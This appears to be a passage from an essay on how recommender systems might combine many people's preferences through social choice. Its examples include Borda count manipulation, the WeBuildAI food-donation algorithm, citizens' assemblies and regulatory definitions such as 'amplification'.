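The synthesis left open who should choose the values. *Social choice* is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A *social welfare function* combines each person's preferences among the possible outcomes, for example by voting or by adding up numbers. The recommender should then follow the policy with the best combined result. The preferences need not be selfish, since a listener may care whether musicians are treated fairly. Recommenders already combine preferences mechanically, as when one person's upvotes affect what another sees.

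The Borda count is a simple voting method in which everyone ranks the options. With $m$ options, the one in position $k$ on a ballot gets $m-k$ points, and the option with the most points wins.

Suppose a video platform sets up a council of two users, two creators and one representative of the operator to decide whether its feed should maximize watch time or survey ratings. The creators and the operator earn more when people watch longer, so they prefer watch time. The users prefer survey ratings. Watch time wins by three votes to two.

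Someone then proposes adding a chronological feed to the ballot. The creators and the operator rank it last, while the users rank it second, below survey ratings and above watch time.

| Option | Points from two creators | Points from the operator | Points from two users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Survey ratings | 2 | 1 | 4 | **7** |
| Chronological feed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

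Survey ratings now win, even though nobody has changed their preference between watch time and survey ratings, and the new option came last by a wide margin. Whoever chooses the options on the ballot can therefore influence the result without persuading anyone.

Whoever allocates the votes can also change the result. If the operator had three votes instead of one, watch time would beat survey ratings by ten points to nine. Members can also vote strategically. If the two creators pretended to prefer a chronological feed to survey ratings, watch time would win by six points to five. Stray and colleagues warn about this kind of misrepresentation, noting that creators usually have an incentive to claim their work is relevant to as many people as possible.

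A different voting rule would not remove the difficulty entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet four modest conditions at once. The rule must work for any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, let no single voter dictate the result, and order any two options based only on how people rank those two.

### A food charity's algorithm

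Stray and colleagues cite one case in which people with conflicting interests built a ranking function together. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff chose a recipient for each donation, and on a busy day one employee might have to place more than 100. Staff often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations.

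The charity wanted an algorithm to rank the possible recipients of each food donation. The main conflict was between need and distance. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but it can neglect poorer neighbourhoods because donors are often in wealthier areas.

The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, and people from donor and recipient organizations. (One of the 23 was in fact a couple who took part together.) Over a year, they each built a model of how they thought the charity should decide. They began by comparing 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, access to food, size, and how recently they had received a donation. From these answers, a program estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor. If $x$ lists a recipient's characteristics and $\beta_i$ lists participant $i$'s weights, the recipient's score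 is

$$\text{score}_i(x)=\beta_i\cdot x$$

Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. They then looked at cases where their rule and the learned model disagreed, and chose which of the two represented them better. Ten chose the learned model.

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. An employee sees the top twelve and makes the final decision.

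All but one of the participants who were asked wanted votes weighted by role. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three employees took part, so each employee's model got about 15 votes in 100, while each of the eight recipient organizations' models got three. The staff kept a large advantage in a process meant to bring in other views, but most of the other participants favoured this because the staff knew the whole operation.

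Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on five months of past donations.

| | Staff decisions | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini index (0 = equal shares, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

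In a simulation of 1,760 donations, the algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas without longer journeys. The simulation cannot show whether the new recipients would have accepted the food. It also doesn't show how much participation contributed, because the researchers compared the algorithm only with staff decisions and random choice. A programmer working alone might have done just as well by giving some weight to poverty and distance.

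The evidence that participation made the algorithm more legitimate is stronger, though it comes from interviews with a small group. Participants said the process made them trust the algorithm and the charity more. The exception was a volunteer who still trusted the algorithm but trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. The staff also learned that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour larger organizations, and that some volunteers cared less about travel time than the staff had assumed.

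The way the researchers asked also influenced the answers. One employee's written rules favoured poor areas, but her choices between pairs favoured short journeys, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She kept the model based on the pairs because she considered it more practical. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a practitioner who built a resource-allocation system reported that many people's priorities had changed greatly by the end of the process. Someone might begin by wanting resources nearby, then start to wonder about poverty after seeing comparisons that included it.

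### Choosing the voters and the options

Such findings support an objection in Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers who want a machine to follow society's views must still make ethical decisions themselves, because society has no single combined view. They must decide who counts, how to find out what those people value, and how to combine the answers. They cannot leave these decisions to the process itself, because it needs initial answers before it can begin. For example, American women got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

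The video platform's council had the same problem. Before anyone voted, somebody had given seats to users and creators but not to people who don't use the platform, decided to ask for rankings, and chosen the Borda count. Children are another difficult case because what a video feed shows them affects them, but many elections exclude people under 15, who make up about a quarter of the world's population.

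Baum concludes that the ethical case for social choice is weak and that designers should pay more attention to these initial decisions. The second point is convincing, but it doesn't make every way of choosing equally arbitrary. For example, the charity's staff decided whom to invite, but the volunteers still corrected a mistaken belief about what volunteers wanted.

In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers people who deliberately influence the values that an AI system will combine. This is a particular concern for recommenders, because a platform that consults its users may already have shaped their opinions.

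People may also dislike every option they are asked to rank. Robertson and Salehi, in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), studied how San Francisco uses an algorithm to assign children to public schools based on their families' rankings. A ranking shows which schools a family prefers to others, but it describes the family's needs only coarsely and incompletely. The Borda count has the same limitation, because a user who hates all three feeds has to give them two, one and no points, just like a user who would be happy with any of them.

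Robertson and Salehi still see a role for preferences. They suggest that families could state how much they care about different features of a school, but say the community would then have to discuss which features to include. Otherwise a system can look democratic while leaving people little power to intervene when something goes wrong.

Another problem is that the people consulted were few and mostly professionals. The charity recruited by email, and all but one of its participants were white. Of the 16 who answered questions about their background, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. The people who eat the food did not take part because, according to Lee and colleagues, the charity had no contact details for them and they generally knew nothing about how the food reached them. Staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them instead. The researchers planned to recruit more widely in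 future. The workshop for the 2022 synthesis had a similar weakness, since product managers and advocates can describe users' interests but may be wrong about them.

### Juries and assemblies

Stray and colleagues mention juries of users and citizens' assemblies as ways to involve more ordinary people. A jury is a small panel that decides particular cases, while an assembly is usually a larger group, chosen partly by lot, that hears from experts and discusses a policy before making recommendations. Ovadya had proposed assemblies for platform decisions in 2021.

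Choosing an assembly's members by lot would make professionals less dominant, and discussion would give members time to learn about an unfamiliar subject. An assembly could also answer Robertson and Salehi's objection if its members were free to propose new options or reject all the existing ones. Baum's objection would remain, because somebody would still have to define the population, write the question and choose the experts.

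Small panels can also miss minorities. If a group makes up 2% of users, the chance that a random panel of 40 includes none of its members is $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%. For a panel of 150, it is about 5%. Organizers can reserve places for particular groups, but then they have to decide which ones.

Meta has tried something close to an assembly. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together thousands of people from many countries online to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Meta held another forum in 2023, about AI chatbots. These trials show that a large platform can organize serious discussions among ordinary users. However, Meta did not ask either group how to weight the signals in a feed, and it was free to ignore their advice.

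No panel can assess billions of posts, so it would have to make more general decisions. An assembly might limit how much news a feed may lose in exchange for less hostility. A jury could write the instructions for the people who label posts, or judge a sample of posts used to train a model. The model would then have to predict how the jury would judge all other posts, which was Shah's worry about such panels in 2019.

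### The problems the synthesis left open

Stray and colleagues listed eight open problems, beginning with the lack of a widely agreed process for choosing values and resolving conflicts between them. They thought juries and methods like the charity's might help but were underdeveloped. Four others concern evidence: better measures, feedback that does not depend on behaviour, ways to optimize for long-term outcomes, and ways to find out what effects recommenders have. Another is designing controls that people want to use. The remaining two are cooperation between companies and academics, and between engineers and lawmakers.

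The gap between engineers and lawmakers can produce rules with strange effects. Several proposed laws refer to "amplification", which one could define as a type of content's share of what people see divided by its share of what is available. Suppose extremist posts make up 5% of available posts and 10% of what people see, giving an amplification of 2. If extremists then flood the platform until their posts are 20% of both, amplification falls to 1, even though the extremist share of what people see has doubled. The draft Digital Services Act also required platforms to offer an option "not based on profiling". Under the EU's broad definition of profiling, this might have ruled out even Twitter's chronological feed, which depends on whom the user follows.

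Researchers have since made progress on several of these problems, publishing more evidence on predicting survey answers and running longer experiments on the effects of ranking. They have done less on how to decide between values. *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) invited papers on trust, fairness, privacy and well-being in recommendation for a 2026 conference, and suggested balancing privacy, diversity and satisfaction through multi-objective optimization as one topic. This technique can rule out a ranking if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Usually many rankings remain, some better for privacy and others for satisfaction, and somebody still has to choose among them.

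In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025), Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines different values into one judgement, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. Deciding how much of a user's privacy a recommender should sacrifice for a useful health warning requires moral aggregation, even if there is only one user. Social aggregation is needed when users give different answers. A Borda count can help with that disagreement, but each user must still decide how much their privacy matters before ranking the options.
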